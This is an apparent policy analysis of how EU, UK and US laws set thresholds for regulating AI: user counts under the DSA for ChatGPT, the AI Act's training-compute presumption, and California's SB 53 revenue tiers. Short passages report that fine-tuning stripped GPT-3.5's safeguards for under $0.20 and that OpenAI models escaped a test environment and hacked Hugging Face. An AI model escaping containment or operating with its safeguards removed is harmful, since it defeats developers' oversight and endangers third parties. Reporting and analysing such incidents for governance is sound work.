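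In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission concluded that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web". A Commission source had told Stieffatre that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X. The Commission has been investigating Grok under X's designation since January 2026, so it has not had to decide what kind of service Grok is.

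The label could also matter under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers search engines but doesn't list chatbots as a category. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think gatekeeper status no longer looks far-fetched, but it is unlikely to come soon. The DMA's presumption requires three financial years above 45 million users, and 2025 was the first full year in which ChatGPT offered web search, so it could not meet that requirement before the end of 2027.

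### What the duties reach

OpenAI counted people who use search, but the Commission's list names all of ChatGPT as the designated service. It is unclear how much of the chatbot the duties cover. In an example The Next Web takes from Politico, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the required risk assessment could cover ChatGPT's chat function, because a designated service has to assess the risks of its "related systems" as well as its own, and the chat function could be one. The Commission has also claimed the power to examine any related system. Snapchat is a precedent against this reading, since the Commission designated its social network but not its private messages. But those two parts are easier to separate than ChatGPT's search and chat. A language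 model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it has searched the web first, so OpenAI could hardly assess one kind of answer without learning something about the other.

The broader reading would matter most for children and lonely people. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said the strictest duties might not cover the risks of emotional dependency and addictive design. The text of the designation decision might settle this, but the Commission had not published it by 6 November, when it last updated its table.

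Some duties will work differently for a chatbot than for a social network:

- **Risk assessment before launches.** Slaughter and May (2026) point out that AI products change quickly through model updates and new features, and that OpenAI will find little guidance on assessing them.
- **The advertising archive.** OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, a few weeks before the designation, and will have to list them publicly.
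- **Data for researchers.** Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, told Jahangir that it was an open question whether researchers could demand training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that these duties cost a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. The lower estimate comes from the research arm of a technology industry group. An AI company with a smaller audience therefore has good reason to care how the Commission counts users of a hybrid chatbot.

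DuckDuckGo uses the same approach as OpenAI in its disclosure, *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*. It counts its chatbot, Duck.ai, separately from its search engine, and includes only chatbot queries that involve a web search. In June 2026 this gave 0.6 million EU users for the chatbot and 22.2 million for the search engine.

This way of counting lets a company influence its own number, because it decides how readily its chatbot searches the web. Suppose a chatbot has 60 million monthly users in the EU, each of whom asks ten questions a month, and the software searches the web for a share *s* of the questions, chosen at random. The number of people who trigger at least one search is

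60 × (1 − (1 − *s*)^10) million

If *s* is 46%, the estimate for ChatGPT, almost all 60 million users count. If the company reduces *s* to 5%, only 24 million count, which puts the chatbot far below the threshold even though its audience is the same. People's questions aren't random, and a chatbot that rarely checked the web would give worse answers about recent events. Still, this change would be much easier than turning users away, and outsiders would find it hard to tell avoidance from an ordinary product decision.

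### The UK's narrower entry

Ofcom classified ChatGPT seven weeks before the Commission did. Ofcom's July register lists "ChatGPT Search" in Category 2A, the tier for search engines, along with Feed Deep Dive, Meta's search tool on Facebook. No other chatbot is in the category under its own name.

The register describes both new entries as AI search assistants and carries a note on each. Ofcom requires OpenAI to meet the Category 2A duties for the search engine and the search content it shows people, but has not found that the duties apply to the entire chatbot where the content "does not amount to search content". The note on Feed Deep Dive is worded almost identically, so even a product built for searching may have parts that the duties don't cover.

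Ofcom's entry makes OpenAI's position clearer than the Commission's does, but it could be awkward to apply. Someone might ask ChatGPT for a clinic's opening hours, which requires a search, and then ask whether their symptoms are worth a visit, which the chatbot may answer without searching. The Category 2A duties would probably cover the first answer but not the second, although the second could do more harm.

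### Risks that grow with the audience

The DSA requires OpenAI to assess illegal content and effects on elections, fundamental rights, public security, children and people's health. User numbers are a reasonable proxy for several of these risks. A chatbot can affect an election by giving wrong voting dates to 159 million people, but almost certainly not by giving them to 500.

User counts fail as a proxy for danger when the danger depends on what a model can do. A model that can find and exploit flaws in a hospital's network is dangerous even if only one criminal has it. The DSA's upper tier would not apply to it, whether the developer had offered it to 300 customers or to nobody.

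The EU covers those dangers mainly through the AI Act, whose heaviest duties for general-purpose models depend mostly on training compute. According to The Next Web, the experts who wrote guidance on those duties singled out nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained to Politico that the guidance focuses more on "so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights".

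OpenAI is therefore subject to two EU laws with different lists of risks, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) warns that the lists don't fully correspond. Both laws could fail to cover a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. It doesn't resemble the dangers on the AI Act list, and the DSA's duties cover it only if they extend beyond search. A user threshold for chatbots themselves would cover this dependence more simply than stretching the definition of a search engine.

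### AI laws that count users

A few laws written for AI use user numbers directly, usually for lighter duties than the DSA's.

| Law | User number | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California's AI Transparency Act | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Detection tool and disclosures for images, video and audio |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; registered end users, with no set number | One factor in designating a model |
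| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 1 million daily users, with revenue tests as alternatives | Foreign firms appoint a local representative |
| China's draft rules on human-like chatbots, December 2025 | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | Security assessment |

California's act has applied since 2 August 2026, seven months later than the legislature first planned. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has over a million monthly visitors or users. The provider must offer a free tool that tells people whether its system made or altered a given image, video or recording, and must embed information about the origin of such content in it. These duties do not apply to AI-generated text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency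 Act becomes operative* says the definition of a covered provider includes makers of text generators. A chatbot that produces only text can therefore be far above the threshold without producing any content that must be labelled.

The wording of the count repeats several problems from platform law. The *California AI Transparency Act* (California Legislature, 2025) requires that a covered system be accessible in California, but not that any of its million users be there. Texas and Florida made the same choice in their platform laws. An earlier draft of the Act averaged the count over the preceding 12 months, as Goldman and Miers advise. The final definition has no averaging period, so an image generator could become a covered provider because of one viral month. The definition also doesn't specify whether a "visitor" who opens the page and generates nothing counts.

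The EU AI Act uses user numbers only as a supplement to other criteria. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the Act's threshold, and Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider. Most concern the model itself, including its size, training data and test results. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion with no set threshold.

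The 10,000 figure matches the DMA's threshold for business users, but a firm that reaches all the DMA's thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper, while a model with 10,000 business users is presumed only to have a wide reach. The Commission still has to weigh the other criteria, so an error in the count is less serious than it was for Stripchat. The criterion also includes companies that build products on a model, which the DSA's count of ChatGPT users leaves out. However, it counts each business once, so an airline that uses the model to answer 40 million passengers counts as much as a consultant who uses it to write invoices.

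South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A foreign AI company without an address in Korea must appoint a representative there if it meets any one of several tests. One test is an average of 1 million daily users in the country over the last three months of the previous year. Others are total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) and revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services. Because meeting one test is enough, the rule covers more firms than the combined test that Goldman and Miers recommend. The revenue tests can also cover a company that sells AI only to other businesses and has hardly any consumers of its own. Since a local representative costs far less than a yearly audit, covering a few firms unnecessarily does little damage.

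In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The rules address the risk that Schaldemose fears the DSA's strictest duties will miss. They would require, for example, a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment once it reached either 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly threshold covers apps with few accounts but many devoted users. An abandoned app with enough dormant accounts would still meet the registered-user threshold, as it could in India.

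A user-count threshold suits the Chinese rules better than it suits most AI laws, because emotional dependence affects the chatbot's users. Time spent would be an even better measure, because long hours with a companion chatbot are close to being dependence in themselves.

### Use that the counts miss

Each of these laws relies on people reaching an AI system through a service whose provider can count them, but much AI use doesn't work this way.

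Many companies use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests and receive answers. Businesses that use OpenAI's models this way do not automatically take on ChatGPT's designation, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. If a developer's own chatbot has 8 million users in the EU, and 40 other companies use its model in apps with 5 million EU users each, up to 208 million people use one model, but no single service comes near the 45 million threshold. A fault that makes the model give dangerous medical advice may affect all 41 services.

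The developer may know only its 40 business customers. It could ask them for their user numbers, but many people would use several of the apps, and the developer couldn't remove the duplicates without knowing who the users were. Amazon Web Services raised a similar problem under the DMA.

Models embedded in larger products also cause the opposite error. When a company adds a chatbot to a social network already in the upper tier, as X did with Grok, the duties can apply to it from the first day, even if hardly anyone uses it. The same chatbot released as a separate app would first need 45 million users. This difference may be reasonable, since the network can show the chatbot to its whole audience at once, but it makes the legal treatment depend on how the company packages the model.

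Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, without an account or further contact with the developer. Download figures are a poor substitute for user numbers, because a company may serve a million customers from one copy, while an automated testing system may download the same model every night without serving any users. California's definition covers whoever produces a system with a million users, but the developer of a downloadable image generator has no reliable way to find out whether the system has that many. The people most likely to want unlabelled fakes also have the most reason to use these uncounted copies.

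The last gap concerns a model that a company uses only internally, for example to write software or do research. Its only users might be a few hundred employees. The DSA covers only services offered to others, so it would not cover such a model even if the user threshold were zero. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much the model does, because one employee can run hundreds of copies at once.

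Laws could count the volume of text a model processes instead of its users. Developers that sell API access usually charge by volume, so they already have the figures, and the measure would include API customers and internal use. It would still miss downloaded copies. It would also be available only once a model was in use, too late for a law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities before release.

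## The EU AI Act's training compute threshold

The EU's AI Act sorts models by training compute, which a developer can estimate before release. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026), a general-purpose model (one that can handle many kinds of task) belongs in the Act's upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion calculations.

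The upper tier contains models, not firms or services, so a company can have one model inside it and another outside. Providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an upper-tier model must also test it for dangerous behavior, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary paperwork unless they are in the upper tier.

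### From notification to reassessment

Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the details. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

1. The provider estimates the model's training compute before the main training run begins.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at it.
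3. The provider can attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify again if the facts change substantially.
5. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider.
6. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It considers the Annex XIII criteria, of which the number of business users is one.
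7. A provider whose model the Commission designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the number, or add benchmarks to it, when this is necessary to keep up with technology.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. The compute threshold is fixed, but this standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can therefore rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities by using test results or forecasts to show that the model is well behind the leaders. The provider can't rely on safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model that refuses to help with weapons still has the ability to do so. The Commission treats the refusal as part of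 the provider's risk management.

Article 52 allows reassessment only of models that the Commission designated. It has no express exit for a model that entered the tier by crossing 10^25 FLOP and is now less capable than the leading models, because the provider is supposed to argue against classification when it notifies the Commission. By contrast, the DSA has a clear rule for services whose user numbers fall.

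### Beside the DMA

The AI Act's rebuttable presumption resembles the one in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but the timetable is very different.

| | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | Two months after meeting the thresholds | Two weeks after meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it |
| Time for the Commission to decide | 45 working days, longer if it investigates | No deadline in Article 52 |
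| Start of the duties | Six months after designation | As soon as the model meets the condition |
| Duties while the Commission considers a rebuttal | Not yet in force | In force |
| Below the threshold | Designation after a market investigation | Designation on Annex XIII criteria |

Unlike a firm under the DMA, an AI developer gains no time by arguing a weak case, because it has to carry out the duties until the Commission replies. The same rule burdens a developer with a good case, since the Commission has no deadline for replying.

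The standard for a rebuttal is nearly the same as under the DMA. The European Commission expects arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption and puts the burden of proof on the provider. The EU courts could therefore require the same "high degree of plausibility" as they did of ByteDance, although no court has yet ruled on a rebuttal under the AI Act. AI developers can at least submit benchmark results, whereas Meta and ByteDance had to argue about how much businesses depend on a service, for which no standard test exists.

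### Which operations count

Providers have to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines sort the common cases as follows:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | Tests that only measure the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
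| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Failed experiments, and research that yields only know-how |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |

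A provider may estimate the total in any way that it believes is accurate to within 30%. One method uses the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they run in seconds, *H* each chip's peak operations per second, and *U* the share of that peak they achieve. The guidelines put the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assume 50% utilization. With these values, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 chips. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that costs about $11 million.

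The other method uses the model's design. For many language models,

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The European Commission works through a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach 10^25.

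Because of the 30% margin, a model with estimated compute between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could actually be above or below the threshold. This range is wide, but much narrower than the gaps between rival user counts under the DSA. Developers keep logs of what their chips do and usually know the size of their training data, so disputes about compute are more likely to be about which operations to include in the total.

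### A model that crosses by a tenth

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations to pretrain a model on a huge body of text and 1 × 10^24 to have an older model write practice problems. It then uses 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, in which the new model attempts the problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
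| Pretraining only | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and practice problems | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 | No, exactly equal |
| All three | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

All three count if the practice problems are private, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If it publishes the problems, the compute used to produce them no longer counts. The total is then exactly 10^25, and the presumption requires more than that, though the model is just as capable. The Commission excludes this compute because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other text on the web, which is a sensible reason for companies that come across the data but hardly applies to the company that made it.

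The rule on discarded samples can also affect whether a developer's total exceeds the threshold. If the developer kept only a tenth of the practice problems and counted only those, its total would be 1.01 × 10^25, which rounds to the threshold at two significant digits. A developer whose true total is 1.1 × 10^25 could have estimated 8.5 × 10^24 in good faith, which is below the threshold but within the 30% margin.

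The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model, so training after release also counts toward the threshold. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would enter the tier if its provider later added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, whatever the provider called the update.

### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that modifies another company's model, for example by training it further, becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original is in the upper tier, so is the new version, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

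The European Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. It can produce odd results:

- A company that spends 5 × 10^24 on modifying a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 becomes a provider, because a third of the original is 4 × 10^24. If it spends the same amount on a model trained with 3 × 10^25, it doesn't.
- If a company spends 2 × 10^24 on modifying a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the combined total is above the threshold. But the modification is less than a third of the original, so neither the original provider nor the modifier has to notify.
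- A company that can't find out or estimate the original's compute has to use a third of 10^25 if the original is in the upper tier. The limit can therefore be much lower for a model whose developer keeps its compute secret.

For now, the Commission expects few modifications to use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and it says that it may change its approach. The original provider has to foresee smaller modifications in its own risk assessment, which can be a heavy burden. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

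### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable metric for a first filter. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can measure compute and estimate it before training starts. Outsiders can also check it to some extent, because a large training run needs thousands of chips that someone has to sell, house and power. Since compute costs money, the threshold also spares developers with small budgets.

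User numbers and revenue, by contrast, exist only after release, and dangerous abilities can be tested only once there is a model. Compute is also harder to understate than a user count.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and do not think it should be the only basis for choosing a developer's safety measures. In their scheme, crossing the threshold triggers notification and closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations, and any further requirements depend on the results. The AI Act is similar in that a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to assess the model's risks, and what it must do to reduce them depends largely on what it finds.

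### Hooker's case against it

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that these thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold chosen for one generation of models is of little use for the next.

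One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It outperforms Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, because more and better training data made up for Llama's smaller size. By the formula in the Commission's guidelines, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations, from 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Training Falcon took about five times as many, 3.8 × 10^24, from 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens.

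Hooker also points out that developers improve models in ways that add little or nothing to training compute, for example by letting them use tools or reason step by step before they answer. The known relationship between scale and performance predicts how well a model will guess the next word, but not the size at which it will gain a particular ability, such as planning a cyberattack. If lawmakers use compute at all, she recommends a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

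Both sides agree that a fixed number goes out of date. They disagree about whether an early warning is worth having if it is less reliable than a later one. Hooker's examples show that compute ranks models badly across generations, but an index that included test results would be available only after training. Her argument is stronger against using 10^25 as a permanent definition of the most advanced models than against requiring developers to notify the regulator of very large training runs.

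### More models above the threshold

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only "a handful of companies" then developed models with systemic risk. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. Such counts rest partly on estimates because most developers don't publish their compute. The total must be considerably higher by now.

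*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. It also estimates that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

A longer list of models above the threshold creates more work for the Commission. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could be far behind the leaders in 2026, so its provider would have a good argument that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have to decide each such case individually. The DMA's right of rebuttal works with a few dozen services, but the number of AI models above the threshold grows every year while the legal test gets easier to escape. If the providers of most new models above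 the threshold have a good rebuttal, the threshold is too low for its purpose.

### Capable models below it

Other models are strong enough to worry about but stay under 10^25 operations. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to its technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for pretraining, a third of the threshold, yet V3 was competitive with the best American models of the time.

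Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, further reduces the compute needed. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Based on the chips' peak speed, this extra training used at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the threshold.

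The compute used to train a teacher model doesn't count toward the student model's total. The compute used to generate the teacher's outputs for training the student does count if those outputs are private, but it adds very little. A model uses about two operations per active parameter to process each token, so generating a billion tokens with a teacher that has a trillion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.02% of the threshold. A company that buys the outputs from a rival would also have to guess the size of the rival's model to calculate this compute.

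The guidelines are stricter with a developer that distills its own model than with one that distills a competitor's. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. A small version of an upper-tier model may therefore inherit that model's status, though the developer could argue otherwise if it pretrained the small version separately.

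Reasoning at run time also weakens the link between training compute and ability. A model can work through a problem at length before answering, or try it many times and keep the best attempt. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model think longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. With no further training, this raised its score on a 30-question mathematics exam from 50% to 57%, or two questions. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that several such techniques let a developer cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times more compute each time the model runs.

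On that estimate, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 3 × 10^25 for a customer who is willing to pay for the extra computing. Most customers won't pay for it, but the risks in the upper tier include a single group using a model to attack a power grid, and such a group could well find the expense worthwhile. Whether a model is dangerous then depends on how much its user spends, which nobody knows when the provider estimates its training compute.

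### Faster progress in training methods

The threshold amount of compute also produces a better model than it used to. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the curves that relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown.

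A rough calculation shows why more chips can't be the main reason. On those curves, each further multiplication of compute by the same factor reduces loss by less. For loss to fall seven times faster through compute alone, compute's yearly growth factor would have to be raised to at least the seventh power. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow by at least 4^7, or about 16,000-fold. No company can buy chips at that rate, so most of the gain has to come from better methods and data.

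These figures are for one company, and loss on code does not measure danger. But if new methods make training ten times as efficient, a model that once needed 10^25 operations needs only 10^24, and the presumption no longer covers it. Such methods take time to spread, which gives the Commission some warning. Even so, models below the threshold in 2027 could be as capable as the leading models were when the Act passed.

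### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for upper-tier models began on 2 August 2025, and since then the Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models. Its power to enforce the duties began a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand information, test a model, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines also cover wrong, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information, including false compute figures.

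On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of upper-tier models also got questions about their extra duties. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 providers, most of which had not yet been in informal contact with the Office.

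There is no public record of any notification, rebuttal or designation. Some secrecy is reasonable because notifications can contain trade secrets. But Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the tier, and it doesn't appear to have done so, 16 months after the duties began. The Commission must have some idea of which models belong on the list, because it chose who got the additional questions.

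The scientific panel also started late. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and there is no report that they have issued an alert about a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, the panel contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment and what they had changed since.

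One of those incidents exposed a limit unrelated to the threshold's value. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The report also put the staff of the AI Office's safety unit at about 40. The Commission learns from notification that a powerful model is coming, but it may have little authority over what the model does in the laboratory until the provider puts the model on the market.

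The EU has amended the Act without changing the threshold. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products to August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. The official text of Articles 51 and 52 shows no amendments, and the Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold.

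### Which platform problems recur

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is in the upper tier without a Commission decision. This avoids the slow designations that hampered the DSA in cases such as Temu and ChatGPT. Enforcement may still be slow, because the AI Office has few staff for a growing number of models.

The Act also had a method for counting compute before anyone had to rely on one in court, whereas the DSA still has no method for counting users. Unlike the DMA's counting annex, the Act's method is only guidance, so the EU courts could reject parts of it, such as the rule that discarded samples count, if a provider asked them to.

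As in India, the lack of a register is a problem. Without the list that Article 52 requires, outsiders can't tell whether a given model is in the tier, below the threshold or exempt after a successful rebuttal, or check whether models cluster just below the threshold. A developer could plan a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations to stay out of the tier, and outsiders wouldn't know unless it published the figure. No such case is on record.

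Arguments about categories, like the one over whether ChatGPT is a search engine, are likely to be rarer but could matter more. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A narrow model, such as one that predicts the weather, is not covered, no matter how much compute its training used. A model that only designs proteins would not be covered either, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

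A developer that stays below 10^25 floating-point operations by distilling a rival's model can end up with a model of nearly the same ability, without the duties that apply above the threshold. By contrast, when Meta removed business sellers from Facebook Marketplace to escape the DMA, it also removed most of the reason for regulating the service.

The AI Act's compute threshold becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve, while the DSA's threshold stays largely current because it depends on the size of the EU's population. The Commission can't fix this just by raising or lowering the compute threshold. Raising it would exempt older, weaker models, but also more efficient ones that are as capable as the leading models. Lowering it would cover those efficient models along with hundreds that pose little risk.

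## California and New York: compute combined with revenue

The EU's AI Act puts the developer of any large enough model in the upper tier, regardless of revenue. California's compute threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have substantial revenue. These rules come from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 is separate from the state's AI Transparency Act, which has a threshold based on user numbers. New York and Illinois have since adopted SB 53's definitions.

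### Two tiers of developer

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

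| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as languages and intended uses | Also summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Protect employees who raise safety concerns | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
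| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes, reviewed every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

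Starting a training run is enough for the law to apply, so it also covers models that a company never releases. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves these models out.

The penalties are weak. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general can't use it against a developer that conceals an incident if its revenue is $400 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

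### From $100 million to $500 million

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer by compute alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill for a hearing that month. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reports that the Working Group had concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter. In response, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to add a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had recently used the same figure in its own proposal.

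The September amendments raised the threshold to $500 million and created the two tiers. They also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025). A developer with $300 million in revenue would have been in the July version's single tier but now has only the basic duties.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the law should focus on the risk of the model, not the size of its developer. They quoted the Working Group, which had called general developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". The Working Group reasoned that such thresholds can miss small but influential developers and can include huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

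Because the law combines revenue with compute, a bank with $50 billion in revenue isn't covered unless it trains a frontier model. The combination doesn't solve the problem of small developers that train powerful models, but DeepSeek, the trade groups' example, is a poor illustration of it. Pretraining DeepSeek's V3 model took about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered it even without a revenue test.

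A better objection is that revenue doesn't measure how much money an AI developer has. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $110 million. A startup could raise $2 billion from investors, train several models at that scale and have almost no customers. Under the statute, the upper tier should cover "well-resourced" developers, but this startup would be in the lower tier.

### A year's delay

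Suppose a developer with a frontier model has revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026. It stays in the lower tier throughout 2026, because only its 2025 revenue counts that year, and enters the upper tier on 1 January 2027.

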